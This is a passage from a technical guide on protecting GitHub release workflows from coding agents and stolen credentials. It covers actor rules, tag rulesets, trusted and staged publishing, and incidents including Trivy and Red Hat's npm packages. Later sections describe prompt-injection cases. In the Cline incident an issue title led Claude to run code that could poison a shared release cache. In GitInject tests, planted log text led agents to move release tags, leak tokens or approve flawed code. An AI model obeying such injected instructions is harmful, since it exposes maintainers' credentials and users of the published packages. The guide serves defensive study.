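GitHub's actor rules are the most direct way to reduce start(r). *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that they entered public preview on 18 June 2026 and became generally available on 17 September. An administrator lists the accounts that may start workflows, and GitHub checks the list before each run. The list can contain individual users, repository roles, GitHub Apps, Copilot and Dependabot. Separate event rules list the events that may start workflows, such as `push` or `pull_request`.

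The final release added a way to apply a rule to particular workflow files, so a team can leave the test workflow open and limit the release workflow to maintainers. Without this, blocking the agent from starting releases would also have blocked it from starting tests. A coding agent produces worse code without test results, so most teams would probably have turned the rule off. Smith also lists two other additions, a page that shows how GitHub has applied the rules and an API for managing them.

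In the release-branch example, suppose the team has restricted creation and updates but has no required reviewer yet, so the counts are 13 and 4. An actor rule that limits the release workflow to maintainers should reduce the first count to 4 as well. The team should check what happens when a contributor re-runs a maintainer's job. If GitHub applies the rule to the original actor, the maintainer, then the nine contributors can still repeat a recent release, and the first count stays at 13.

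GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes the feature as preventing GitHub from running a workflow file that an attacker has modified. This holds only if the attacker's account isn't on the list, because GitHub still runs whatever file is in the commit when the account is on the list.

A rule that covers only `release.yml` is also weak because the credential belongs to the environment, not to the file. Someone who can edit workflow files could add `other.yml`, name the same environment in it, and start it from a matching ref. Extending the rule to every file except the test workflow doesn't solve this, because the same person could name the environment in their version of the test workflow. The agent can't do either without `workflows: write`, which is another reason to withhold that permission. To stop contributors from doing this, the team still needs a ruleset on the refs.

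#### Start with a trial

Event rules can block more than a team expects. Houwing points out that a list of permitted events blocks any event left off it, and that a badly scoped policy can block Dependabot, release automation or required tests. Teams on GitHub Enterprise Cloud can find such errors safely in evaluate mode, in which GitHub reports what a rule would have blocked but lets the run continue. For other plans, which lack this mode, Houwing suggests applying the policy to a small, known set first.

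GitHub used a similar approach for its own default rule against `pull_request_target`. It first ran the rule in evaluate mode, then scheduled two-hour trial periods on 9 and 16 November, during which blocked workflows would fail with an error message. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) gives these dates and tells owners who need exceptions to use a policy for particular workflow files. A team without evaluate mode can copy the trial periods by turning on its policy for an afternoon when no release is due, looking at what failed, and turning it off again if necessary.

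The protections cover all public repositories, but only some plans include them for private ones. Administrators can find them in the repository's settings under Actions, in the Policies section. They can also remove a rule there, so actor rules don't change the administrator's position in the count.

### Approval before a bot's code runs

For pull requests from Copilot and other bots, the approval step from section 2 requires a person to approve before the agent's push can start the job, which is earlier than a merge review.

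This approval limits what the agent can do through the test workflow, where a job may have access to repository secrets. GitHub also warns that a pull request from one Copilot automation could start another, and it keeps the approval step partly to stop workflows from running automatically in such a chain.

Anyone who approves the run has to review more than the workflow files, because a changed test script can read any secret the job receives. In the running example, all 13 people can approve it, including the one who gave the agent its task. Someone waiting for the tests has an incentive to approve the run before reading the changes.

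The approval also depends on how the agent connects to GitHub. In the running example, the agent pushes with a GitHub App's token, which starts workflows normally, so there may be no run to approve. The team could use an actor rule to keep the App from starting any workflow and let people start the tests instead. This would make sense if the tests need a secret. Otherwise, the agent would lose its quick feedback for very little added protection.

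### The hold on suspicious runs

The automatic hold from section 1, which GitHub announced on 28 July 2026, depends on how suspicious a run looks to GitHub. Public repositories on GitHub.com have this protection without any setup, but GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves, does not.

GitHub hasn't published the signals it uses, the threshold for a hold or the expected rate of false alarms, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026). Keeping the signals from attackers makes sense, but it also means a team can't predict which runs GitHub will hold, so the feature can't reduce any number in the table. An agent's unwanted release might also look exactly like a normal one, with an unchanged workflow file and a plausible version number.

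The hold is still worth having because it adds no work until it stops a run, and it may catch a stolen token that the team's own rules would have accepted. TechRepublic advises owners to decide in advance what a reviewer must check: who started the run, what changed in the workflow directory, which permissions the run requests, and whether it downloads or executes unfamiliar code. Reviewers should pass unclear cases to someone else instead of approving them to clear the queue. If the repository has an agent, they should also check the scripts that the workflow calls.

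### How Buildkite and GitLab check identity

Buildkite, another service for running builds, lets a team put the identity check on the secret itself. Since 28 September 2026, people who can both edit a pipeline and manage its cluster (a group of build machines and their settings) have been able to create secrets in the pipeline's settings. They can limit each secret by branch, queue, build source or build creator (Buildkite (2026)). In the release-branch example, one condition could require that the branch matches `release/*` and that one of the four maintainers created the build.

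Unlike GitHub's actor rules, the condition stays with the credential, so a contributor can't get around it by adding another build file. But a separate group of people can change the condition, and a team has to count them as it counts GitHub's administrators.

Buildkite doesn't always verify who created a build. When someone starts a build in its web interface, Buildkite has their login. When a push to GitHub starts the build, Buildkite copies the creator's name from the latest commit and passes it to the job. If the condition on the secret relies on the same information, an agent could meet it by writing a maintainer's name in the commit's author field. A team should test this with a harmless secret before relying on the condition. Accepting only builds that people start in the web interface would avoid the problem.

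GitLab, a repository host with its own build system, puts the check on the environment. On its paid plans, an administrator can protect an environment and list the users, groups or roles that may deploy to it. A deployment job fails if the person or bot running it isn't on the list. Listing only the four maintainers would reduce both numbers in the example from 15 to 4, even if everyone could still create release branches. On GitHub, the same result requires both a ruleset and an actor rule.

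GitLab's list still doesn't show who wrote the code. If a maintainer runs the deployment on a branch that the agent changed, GitLab checks the maintainer. Branch rules are therefore necessary on GitLab too.

GitLab (2026) has since announced a secrets manager that limits a secret to the job that needs it. It also published a security standard for work with agents. The standard's first stage is to authorise every actor's access. The announcement promotes GitLab's products and gives no evidence on how well these controls work, but authorising actors first makes sense because a team can't judge whether an agent's job should have a secret until it knows which identity the agent uses.

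### Should bots and people follow the same rules?

Some teams will prefer one strict set of rules for everyone, with good reason. A server can check a token but not whether a person or a program is using it. In the October campaign, a rule against bots would not have stopped an attacker who was using a person's account. Rules that are strict only for bots also give developers a reason to lend the agent their login when it reaches a limit. The limit then no longer restricts the agent, and the team loses the record of who acted.

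A rule that applies to every identity is also easier to check. In the release-branch example, if all 15 identities must meet the same requirement, nobody has to review exceptions when a person leaves or a new bot is added.

Agents differ from people in ways that matter for access. A maintainer is unlikely to follow malicious instructions in an issue comment, but an agent might. An agent can also repeat a mistake in many branches before anyone notices. And it doesn't need some of the access that people do, so giving it the same permissions as a human contributor would violate the principle of least privilege.

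Treating bots and people equally works worst for approvals, because one person with two agents can then meet a rule that was supposed to involve three people. Making the rules so strict that people can't do ordinary work doesn't help either, because the team will soon add exceptions.

The two views are compatible if the team applies them to different things. The release path should have the same rules for everyone, since the damage from a bad release doesn't depend on who started it. The agent should have further limits, such as its own branch prefix and no permission to start workflows by hand. Only people should be able to approve a release. The team should enforce these limits through the agent's own identity, and make that identity convenient enough that nobody wants to lend the agent theirs.

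Even a strict check on who started a workflow does not examine the files that the workflow restores from its cache. In December 2024, attackers got code into the build of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, and planted files in its build cache. The project's own release workflow then restored those files and built two malicious releases, as Houwing describes.

### The actor rule for the running example

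The running example publishes from tags, and its environment already requires a maintainer's approval where the plan allows it. The team can now add a policy that limits who starts the release workflow:

```
Actions policy: release
workflow file:   .github/workflows/release.yml
allowed actors:  Maintain and Admin roles
allowed events:  push
```

The three maintainers need the Maintain role for this to work. The policy leaves out `workflow_dispatch`, so nobody can start a release by hand. The test workflow has no actor rule, so the agent's pushes still start tests.

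The team should test the policy by having the agent tag a commit that is already on `main`. If the policy fails to block the job, the team should reject it at the environment. The team should also have a contributor re-run an old release, again without approving the job.

If the policy works, the agent can still create `v9.9.9`, but that tag no longer starts `release.yml`. The other bot can't start a release this way either. Each would need a commit to which someone else has already added another workflow that names the `publish` environment. Apart from that case, both counts fall from 15 to 13 before any approval.

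The nine contributors remain because they can write such a workflow and tag their own commit. On a public repository or GitHub Enterprise, their job waits for a maintainer to approve it. In a private repository on the Team plan, the job gets the credential immediately, because the ref matches `v*` and nothing yet restricts who can create that tag.

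## Protect the release path that starts from a tag

Many projects release from tags because a tag ties the version number that users see to one commit. Maintainers can keep merging changes into `main` and push a tag to start the release workflow only when they want to publish. Users often assume that a version tag marks code the project has reviewed.

Git doesn't guarantee this. A tag shows only that an identity with permission to create it put that name on that commit. That commit may never have been reviewed or merged, and GitHub also reads the release workflow from it, as section 1 explains.

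In March 2026, an attacker used this release path to publish a malicious version of Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source security scanner. According to GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the tag `v0.69.4` pointed to a commit outside `main` where the attacker had changed the release workflow and disabled a validation step. Trivy's own pipeline then built the release and distributed it through the usual channels for about three hours.

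The running example has the same weakness, because no rule yet limits who may create the `v*` tags that its `publish` environment admits.

### The steps of a protected release

A release from a tag should pass through these steps in order:

1. An allowed identity creates the tag. Rulesets stop everyone else from creating it, and stop anyone from moving or deleting it later.
2. GitHub compares the tag with the environment's tag pattern.
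3. A required reviewer approves the job.
4. A check that the tagged commit can't alter confirms that the commit is on `main`.
5. The job publishes the package.

Section 4 set up the environment and its reviewers. The first step needs two rulesets:

```
Ruleset 3: who can create release tags
targets:  tags matching v*
rules:    restrict creations
bypass:   the "maintainers" team, always allow

Ruleset 4: release tags stay where they are
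targets:  tags matching v*
rules:    restrict updates and deletions
bypass:   nobody
```

If a single ruleset held all three rules, the maintainers' bypass would cover all of them, so anyone who stole a maintainer's token could move any published tag. In "always allow" mode, GitHub records a bypass for each new release tag, and releases are rare enough for that record to be useful.

The fourth ruleset has to restrict both updates and deletions. Otherwise a maintainer, or someone who stole a maintainer's token, could delete a tag and recreate it on another commit. Xygeni's *Tags are not immutable* describes a scanner check that, for this reason, reports any tag that lacks either restriction.

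The pattern in the rulesets must cover every tag that the environment admits. If the rulesets covered only `v*.*.*`, the agent could still create `v9`, which the environment would admit. The team should also use the agent's token to test both pushing a tag and creating a release, because creating a release can also create a tag.

GitHub (2022) first introduced tag protection rules, a simpler feature that let only the Maintain and Admin roles create or delete matching tags. Rulesets have since replaced these rules, but npm's and PyPI's guides still recommend tag protection under the old name.

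Projects that publish a GitHub action often move a short tag such as `v1` to each new release so that users get updates automatically. The fourth ruleset blocks this. Excluding `v1` from the ruleset would expose everyone who uses that tag, so it's safer to publish only full version numbers and let users choose when to update.

### Where to check that the commit is on `main`

A maintainer can still tag the wrong commit by mistake, and so can someone with a maintainer's token. Git can compare the tagged commit with `main`:

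```
git fetch origin main
git merge-base --is-ancestor TAGGED_COMMIT FETCH_HEAD
```

The second command succeeds only if the tagged commit is part of `main`'s history. Running it at the start of the release workflow catches honest mistakes, but an attacker who writes the tagged commit can delete the step from that commit's workflow file. Keeping the check in a reusable workflow in another repository doesn't solve this by itself, because the attacker can delete the call to it too.

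The check is reliable in any of these places:

- **In a custom deployment protection rule.** The team's GitHub App, which section 4 describes, makes the comparison on its own server.
- **With the required reviewer.** The reviewer opens the commit on GitHub and looks for `main` among the branches that contain it. This needs no extra software, but the reviewer has to remember to do it.
- **Before the tag exists.** A workflow on `main` creates the tag, and nobody else has permission to create one.

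A team can also release from `main` directly and add the tag afterwards. The environment then allows deployments only from `main`, and GitHub's ordinary ref check enforces this. This suits private repositories on the Team plan, which have neither required reviewers nor custom rules.

A commit can be in `main`'s history without anyone having reviewed it on its own. Suppose the first commit in an agent's pull request adds a harmful script and the second removes it. A reviewer who reads only the overall diff won't see the script. If the team uses an ordinary merge commit, both commits join `main`'s history, and a tag on the first one passes the check.

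Squash merging avoids the problem by combining the pull request into one new commit. A team that prefers merge commits can accept only commits on `main`'s first-parent history, which leaves out the individual commits from merged branches. The check should also require the new release to contain the previous one. Otherwise, someone could publish an old commit with a known vulnerability under a new version number.

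### A person, an App or an agent

The choice of who creates the tag determines what an attacker needs to put one on an unreviewed commit.

| Who creates the tag | What an attacker needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A maintainer | One maintainer's login or token | People sometimes tag the wrong commit |
| A release App, after a merge | The App's private key or a token made from it | The team has another powerful credential to protect |
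| The coding agent | The agent's token, or text that misleads the agent | A ruleset can't limit the agent to commits on `main` |

Having a maintainer create release tags is the simplest choice for a project with occasional releases. The main risk is that an agent on the maintainer's laptop may use the same login.

A release App makes more sense when releases are frequent. Its workflow runs on `main` after someone merges a version change, and it tags the commit that merge produced. The workflow has to push the tag with the App's own token, because a tag pushed with the `GITHUB_TOKEN` wouldn't start the release workflow. The team should keep the App's private key in an environment restricted to `main`, remove people from the third ruleset's bypass list, and add the App to the actor rule from section 5. Merging the version change then starts a release, so reviewers have to treat the merge as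 one.

The coding agent shouldn't create release tags. GitHub can limit which tag names the agent uses but not which commits it tags, so an agent allowed to release reviewed code could also release its own unreviewed code. The agent can instead do most of the routine work, without any new permission, by opening a pull request that updates the version number and changelog. After a person approves the pull request, a maintainer or the release App creates the tag.

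### Trusted publishing on PyPI and npm

These rules protect the release path that leads to the credential, but someone who steals a stored credential can use it without following that path. Three days after the Trivy release, the attacker used separately stolen credentials to push two more malicious versions straight to Docker Hub, a registry for container images. GitHub has no corresponding tags or releases, so no rule in the repository could have stopped them.

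With trusted publishing, a project has no registry password or key to store. Trail of Bits' *Trusted publishing* (2023) describes the exchange on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages:

1. The release job requests an OIDC token from GitHub. The token identifies the repository, the workflow and, if the job names one, the environment.
2. The job sends this token to PyPI.
3. PyPI verifies it and looks for projects whose owners have chosen to trust those details.
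4. PyPI returns a short-lived token that can publish only to those projects.
5. The job uploads the package with that token.

The second token expires within 15 minutes, according to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, the command-line tool makes the exchange automatically. npm requires the repository owner, repository name and workflow filename to match, and checks the environment name if the project has set one.

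Anyone who copied a stored token could publish from their own computer, often to more packages than the workflow needed, until someone revoked the token. With trusted publishing, the attacker normally has to run a job on GitHub, which leaves a record. GitHub says that when a package suddenly stops using trusted publishing, the community takes this as a sign that someone may have stolen a credential.

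#### What someone who controls the workflow can do

Trusted publishing doesn't prove that a release is legitimate. PyPI advises projects to treat a trusted publisher like an API token, because by default anyone who can commit to the repository can change the publishing workflow.

An attacker compromised npm packages from Red Hat, a software company, in June 2026. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) reports that the attacker used a maintainer's GitHub account to publish more than 30 malicious packages from short-lived branches, each with a workflow that had the same filename as the real one. The attacker didn't have to bypass the rules on `main`, because npm checks the workflow's filename but not its branch. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the account's compromise to a malicious code editor extension.

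The packages even had valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built and from which commit. The record named the throwaway branch, but npm didn't require builds to come from a trusted branch. Anyone who relies on provenance should check the ref as well as the repository.

BoostSecurity hasn't seen Red Hat's npm configuration, but infers from the successful publishes that it didn't require an environment. An environment restricted to release refs would have closed this route. PyPI's trusted publishing has the same limitation, as BoostSecurity notes, and the same remedy.

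Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* (2026) explains the two-part remedy. The registry must require the environment's name, and GitHub must restrict which refs can use that environment. Neither part works alone, for the same reasons as with the cloud trust policies in section 4.

This didn't cover every route in the June campaign, because some attackers pushed directly to `main`, sometimes after using a stolen administrator account to remove its protection. The article recommends keeping administrator rights on an account that nobody uses for daily work, so that an attacker with one stolen login can't both change the rules and publish.

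#### Details that can undo the setup

Since September, an npm package can have several trusted publishing configurations. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) states that a job needs to match only one of them. Unlike an added branch ruleset, which can only tighten access, an added configuration can only widen access to the package. If a team adds a configuration that requires an environment but leaves the old one in place, a job that matches the old one can still publish.

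npm also continues to accept traditional tokens until a maintainer selects the setting that disallows them. And when one workflow calls another, npm checks the filename of the calling workflow, so a reusable workflow in a protected repository doesn't add the restriction that it can add for a cloud service.

PyPI links trusted publishers to projects, so removing a maintainer from a project doesn't remove the publishers that person set up. A team should review its trusted publishers whenever someone leaves.

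The release workflow should build the package in one job and publish it in another. In outline:

```
on: push of a tag matching v*

job "build":
  permissions:  contents: read
  steps:        run the tests, build the package, save the file

job "publish":
  needs:        build
  environment:  publish
  permissions:  id-token: write
  steps:        fetch the saved file, send it to the registry
```

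The `id-token: write` permission lets a job request an OIDC token. The build job runs the project's scripts and dependencies, so it shouldn't have that permission. A malicious dependency could still change the package during the build, but it couldn't request a token to publish others. npm's example also turns off caching in release builds, which blocks the method the attackers used at Ultralytics.

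### Staged publishing

npm now offers a second approval outside GitHub. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) made staged publishing generally available on 22 May. The release job uploads the finished package to a queue, and nobody can install that version until a maintainer approves it with two-factor authentication.

npm doesn't require two-factor authentication to stage a package, so an automated job can do it, but the job's OIDC token can't approve what it staged. A maintainer can inspect or download the package before approving it. Since September, the approval button has worked only after npm's malware scan has finished.

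A trusted publishing configuration can be set to allow only staging, and npm then rejects direct publishing from that workflow. This has been the default for new configurations since 3 September. Configurations created before 20 May allow only direct publishing unless someone changes them.

This helps a repository with an agent because the pipeline never has enough authority to release a package. An attacker who controls the workflow, the tag and the environment still needs a maintainer's second factor. BoostSecurity believes this would have stopped the automated publishing at Red Hat.

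The protection depends on what maintainers do before they approve a release. npm is introducing batch approval, which lets a maintainer release up to 100 packages with one two-factor check. This is convenient for projects with many packages, but it makes it easier to approve one that nobody has opened. npm's instructions also don't require the approver to be someone other than the person who started the release.

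Some developers want authors to sign packages themselves, as they do in Linux distributions. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* reports one reply, that a compromised build system would sign the malicious package too. This is true if the signing key is stored in the pipeline. Signing on a separate device would add a check much like staged approval, but the maintainer would have to look after another key. Staged publishing is easier for most small teams to adopt.

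### Immutable releases

An agent with `contents: write` can replace files on GitHub's own release page, and registry controls don't prevent this. GitHub made immutable releases generally available in October 2025 to protect these files. Once a team publishes a release with the setting on, nobody can change its files or move its tag. The team can still delete the release and then the tag, but nobody can use that tag name again, according to GitHub's *Immutable releases*.

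GitHub also creates a signed record of the tag, the commit and the files, which users can compare with their download. The team should create a draft release and attach all the files before publishing it, because they can't add any later.

The setting applies only to new releases (GitHub's *Immutable releases are now generally available* (2025)), so older tags still need a ruleset. It also preserves whatever someone publishes, so an agent with `contents: write` could publish an immutable release containing its own files for any tag that has no release yet. Creating the GitHub release in the same workflow as the package leaves the agent less time to do this.

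### The `trivy-action` compromise

On 19 March 2026, the day of the malicious Trivy release, the attacker also moved 76 of the 77 version tags in `trivy-action`, the action that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. That count comes from Aqua Security's advisory, which GitHub reproduces. Early outside reports gave slightly different figures, such as 75 of 76 in BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026). The attacker also moved all seven tags of a related action, `setup-trivy`.

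Projects that referred to these actions by tag then ran code that collected their credentials. The real scan ran afterwards, so the results looked normal. The `trivy-action` tags were unsafe for about 12 hours.

The compromise began with an earlier theft in February. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says the company's first attempt to replace its credentials was incomplete and left the attacker with access. The attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials as the team created them. A team should therefore revoke all old credentials before it issues new ones, even if this interrupts its work.

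The table shows how the controls in this section would have affected the two parts of the attack.

| Control | The moved `trivy-action` tags | The `v0.69.4` release |
|---|---|---|
| Ruleset against tag creation | No effect, because the tags already existed | Would have blocked it only if the compromised account couldn't bypass the rule |
| Ruleset against updates and deletions | Would have blocked the moves if the attacker couldn't edit the ruleset | No effect, because the tag was new |
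| Immutable releases | Would have protected releases published with the setting on | No effect |
| Required reviewer on the environment | No effect, because moving a tag needs no release job | Would have withheld the environment's credentials until someone approved |
| Check that the commit is on `main` | No effect | Would have stopped the job if it ran outside the tagged commit |
| Trusted publishing | No effect | No effect, because the project's own workflow published the release |
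| npm's staged publishing | No effect | No effect, because Trivy isn't distributed through npm |

The second row holds only if the attacker could not disable the ruleset, which may not have been true for Trivy. StepSecurity, a security company, reports that someone used the token stolen in February to make the repository private and delete releases, which suggests the token had administrator rights. If the credential used in March had the same rights, the attacker could have disabled a ruleset before moving the tags.

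The creation rule might not have helped much either, because the attacker started the release with `aqua-bot`, the project's service account. A team that releases through a bot normally has to let it create tags. Checking the commit is a better safeguard here because it doesn't depend on which account created the tag.

Only the tag `0.35.0` stayed in place. According to the advisory, it was protected by immutable releases, which the team had turned on shortly before publishing that version. Aqua Security's blog also includes an outside partner's explanation that this tag already pointed to the commit the attacker was using as a base, so moving it would have achieved little. The attacker may therefore never have tried to move it, so its survival is weak evidence that the feature works. GitHub documents that immutable releases lock the tag, which is a better reason to use them.

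After the attack, GitHub showed an "Immutable" label beside the moved tags. Aqua Security thinks the attacker may have published immutable releases after moving the tags, and warns users not to rely on the label alone. A tag with the label can't move now, but it may have pointed to a different commit earlier. Immutability also made the cleanup harder, because Aqua Security couldn't reuse the old tag names and had to publish the original commits under new names.

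Users of an action can protect themselves by pinning it to a full commit SHA, but only if the actions it calls are pinned too. Versions of `trivy-action` from before 9 April 2025 didn't pin `setup-trivy`, so a project that pinned one of those versions could still run the malicious code through `setup-trivy`.

### The finished release path for the running example

Suppose the example's package is on npm. The team has added the third and fourth rulesets and keeps the environment and actor rule from the previous sections. It then creates this trusted publishing configuration:

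```
repository:          example/package
workflow file:       release.yml
environment:         publish
direct publishing:   off
changing dist-tags:  off
```

A dist-tag is npm's own label, such as `latest`, that determines which version users get by default. A workflow that can change these labels could send users back to an old, vulnerable version, so the team does not grant it that permission.

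npm requires the first successful publish within two days of creating a configuration, so the team should create it just before a planned release and approve the staged version promptly. Once that release has worked, the team disallows traditional tokens on npm, deletes the credential from the environment and revokes it.

A release now goes like this:

1. The agent opens a pull request that changes the version to 1.4.0, and a person reviews and merges it.
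2. A maintainer tags the merged commit as `v1.4.0`.
3. GitHub checks the rulesets, the actor rule and the environment's tag pattern.
4. Another maintainer confirms that the commit is on `main` and approves the job.
5. The job stages the package, and npm scans it.
6. A maintainer inspects the package and approves it with two-factor authentication.

The agent can no longer start a release with `v9.9.9`, because it can't create the tag. Four identities, down from 13, can run unreviewed code in the publishing job before any approval. The same four can start a new release. Contributors may still be able to re-run an old one, but npm doesn't accept the same version number twice.

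In a public repository or on GitHub Enterprise, the required reviewer reduces both counts to zero, unless the administrator changes the settings. In a private repository on the Team plan, each of the four can still tag an unreviewed commit, stage the result and approve it on npm. That team should release from `main` and restrict the environment to that branch. The review rules on `main` then stop a maintainer from publishing unreviewed code alone, and staged publishing still requires a second factor.

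## Keep the agent's jobs apart from the jobs that hold credentials

The rules in section 6 control who can create a release tag and which commits can pass to the publishing job, but they don't control everything a release job uses. If the job restores files that another job saved, whoever controls that other job can put code into the release without touching a branch, a tag or an environment. The formula for reach in section 5 leaves out this kind of control, because it counts only identities that can change a matching ref or start a run on one.

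Cline, an open-source AI coding agent, had this weakness for seven weeks. An agent that sorted the project's new issues had no release credentials, but it shared a cache with a job that did. GitHub uses the cache to keep files, such as downloaded dependencies, between runs to save time.

### The Cline incident

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that started Claude, Anthropic's language model, whenever someone opened an issue. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it, and Claude could run shell commands on the runner. According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's account of the incident (Rizwan, 2026), the job's token could only read the repository and write to issues.

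The triage job ran on the default branch, so it shared a cache with the nightly release job. Code running in the triage job could put altered files in that cache, and the nightly job would restore and run them with its publishing credentials. Willison (2026) describes both workflows as using the same cache name, but Rizwan points out that a workflow can reach the cache even if caching doesn't appear in its file. Deleting the cache step from an agent's workflow therefore doesn't separate the two jobs.

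Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases. That didn't help, because the nightly credentials could publish production versions too. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two registries for editor extensions, tie a publishing token to the publisher rather than to a single extension. On npm, Cline published its nightly and production versions under the same package name.

#### What the researcher demonstrated

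Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. He tried several more times to reach Cline, then published his findings in *Clinejection* on 9 February. He had tested the first step on his own copy of the repository, where an issue title got Claude to run his code in every attempt. In a later note, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, he stresses that he didn't test on Cline's repository. He used Cline's workflow files and his earlier research on caches to work out the remaining steps, from the triage job to the credentials.

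#### What Cline confirmed

Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of the publication and began replacing its credentials. It replaced the tokens for the two extension registries, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Staff then checked npm's page of the organisation's tokens, which showed none active but didn't list the exposed token.

The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously and claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

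On 17 February at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, an unknown person used the remaining npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Apart from the version number, the only change was an added step to install OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate open-source program. Cline released a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, about eight hours after it was published, according to the copy of Cline's advisory in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7*. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, but Particle.news is an aggregator, and download counts include automated systems.

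Cline compared every release from the exposure period with its source code or its release records, and found no other unauthorised version.

#### What nobody has confirmed

SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. Rizwan describes only what an attacker could have done through the cache. Khan found failed nightly runs from 31 January to 3 February that resembled the traces of a cache attack tool he had published. Someone may therefore have tampered with the cache before the flaw became public, but Khan couldn't tell whether they had got in through the triage agent. The cache is the most likely route, but the evidence is circumstantial.

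Cline has since removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also moved npm publishing to short-lived OIDC tokens, so no stored token can stay valid after a cleanup, as this one did for eight days. Short-lived tokens alone wouldn't stop an attack through a poisoned cache, because code running in the nightly job could request its own token.

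The attack on Ultralytics in December 2024 (section 5) had also reached a release workflow through its cache. Cline was easier to attack, because a stranger only had to open an issue.

### Five things that jobs share

The cache is one of several channels between an agent's job and a release job.

| What the jobs share | What can cross | How to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency cache | Altered files that the release job restores and runs | Restore no cache in a job that builds or publishes a release |
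| Build artifact (a file that a run saves for later use) | A program built from unreviewed code | Build the release again from the reviewed commit |
| Self-hosted runner | Leftover files, running processes and saved logins | Use separate machines, or a fresh one for each job |
| Chained workflow | Files, logs and names from the first run | Treat them all as untrusted data, and never run them |
| Registry account | The power to publish production versions | Use separate package names and publisher accounts for test releases |

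GitHub already partly separates caches by branch. A run can restore files from its own branch and the default branch, but not from another working branch, so what the agent caches on `agent/fix-typo` doesn't reach a release. The risk comes from agents that run on the default branch, because runs on other branches can restore what they cache. Since June 2026, runs that strangers can trigger have had only read access to the default branch's cache (section 4), which should block the route used at Cline.

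That restriction may not cover an agent that runs every morning and reads the issues that came in overnight. Because a schedule starts the run, the job may still be able to write to the cache, even though it reads text written by strangers. If release builds don't use the cache, each release takes a few minutes longer, but it no longer matters to those builds whether the agent's job can write to it.

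The release workflow in section 6 passes an artifact from its build job to its publishing job. This is reasonable because both jobs belong to one run on one commit. A package built in the agent's test run would be unsafe to publish, even if someone has since reviewed the commit, because the agent's scripts could have changed the package on the machine that built it. Agents should also have no job in the release workflow, because that job could save a file under the name that the publishing job expects.

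Anyone who can edit a workflow file can change the runner label in it and send a job to the release machine, so the labels teams often rely on to separate jobs on self-hosted runners don't protect that machine. Organisations can instead restrict a group of runners to chosen repositories, which is a reason to keep deployment in its own repository. Any job on a cloud machine can normally use the role attached to that machine, even if the job has no secrets.

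If a team moves to trusted publishing and adds its nightly workflow as a second trusted publisher for the main package, that workflow can still publish production versions, as Cline's nightly token could. Khan recommends a separate package and a separate publisher account for nightly releases.

#### Instructions in a test log

A chained workflow can pass on instructions as well as files. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that repairs failed builds in *GitInject*. The agent could push to the repository, and a second workflow gave it the failed build's log. Instructions in a test's error message led the agent to move a release tag to an unreviewed commit in all five runs.

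The attack worked only from an account with push access. When the same change came from a fork, GitHub left out the pull request details that the second workflow needed, and the job didn't run. This omission protects against strangers but not against a coding agent that can push branches, because its failed tests could mislead the repair agent in the same way. In the running example, the fourth ruleset would have blocked the attempt to move the tag.

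### Untrusted code and `pull_request_target`

The `pull_request_target` event is useful for jobs that need more access than GitHub gives to a pull request from a fork, such as adding a label. GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch, and the job can use the repository's secrets and a token with write access. This is safe as long as the job runs nothing from the pull request.

The usual mistake starts with a test that needs a secret. The test fails on pull requests from forks, so a maintainer switches the trigger to `pull_request_target` and has the job fetch the proposed code. The test then passes, but a stranger's build script now runs with access to the secret. Protecting the workflow file doesn't prevent this, because the stranger doesn't need to change it.

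If an agent can run shell commands, text in a proposed file may be enough to make it run a command, even if the job never builds the code. Rizwan compares Cline's setup to giving every GitHub user shell access. A team should treat reading untrusted files in such a job as running untrusted code.

Since 2 December 2026, GitHub has blocked `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories (section 4). The block wouldn't have stopped Cline's agent, which started from an issue. Workflows that start from a comment, or when another workflow finishes, can also use secrets, so moving a blocked job to one of these events doesn't fix the problem.

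Splitting the job in two is better. An ordinary `pull_request` run can test the proposed code without secrets and save the result as a small data file. A second workflow, which never fetches the code, then reads the file and posts the result. Before posting, it should check that the file contains only the expected values, such as a number and the word "passed" or "failed".

### GitInject's tests on real workflows

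Isbarov and colleagues built GitInject to attack AI agents in real GitHub workflows. For each test, it creates a temporary repository, installs a workflow, submits the attack, and checks what happened. They tested eleven attacks on five workflows that use agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. In 15 of 23 combinations of attack and workflow, the attack succeeded against at least one model. Each test gave the same result in all five runs.

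The damage depended heavily on what the job could reach:

- **The job's own token.** GitHub's standard step for fetching code leaves the GITHUB_TOKEN on the runner by default. Some agents found it there and posted it in a public comment.
- **A secret.** Google's example workflow normally runs on `pull_request`, which gives forks no secrets. Isbarov and colleagues changed the trigger to `pull_request_target`, and an attack could then get the project's key for Google's Gemini model.
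- **Other repositories.** An issue got Cline's agent to list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. A token limited to one repository couldn't have listed them.
- **A say in the review.** Some agents overlooked a planted security flaw because the pull request told them to. This needed no shell and no token, so the damage depends on whether the agent's approval counts.

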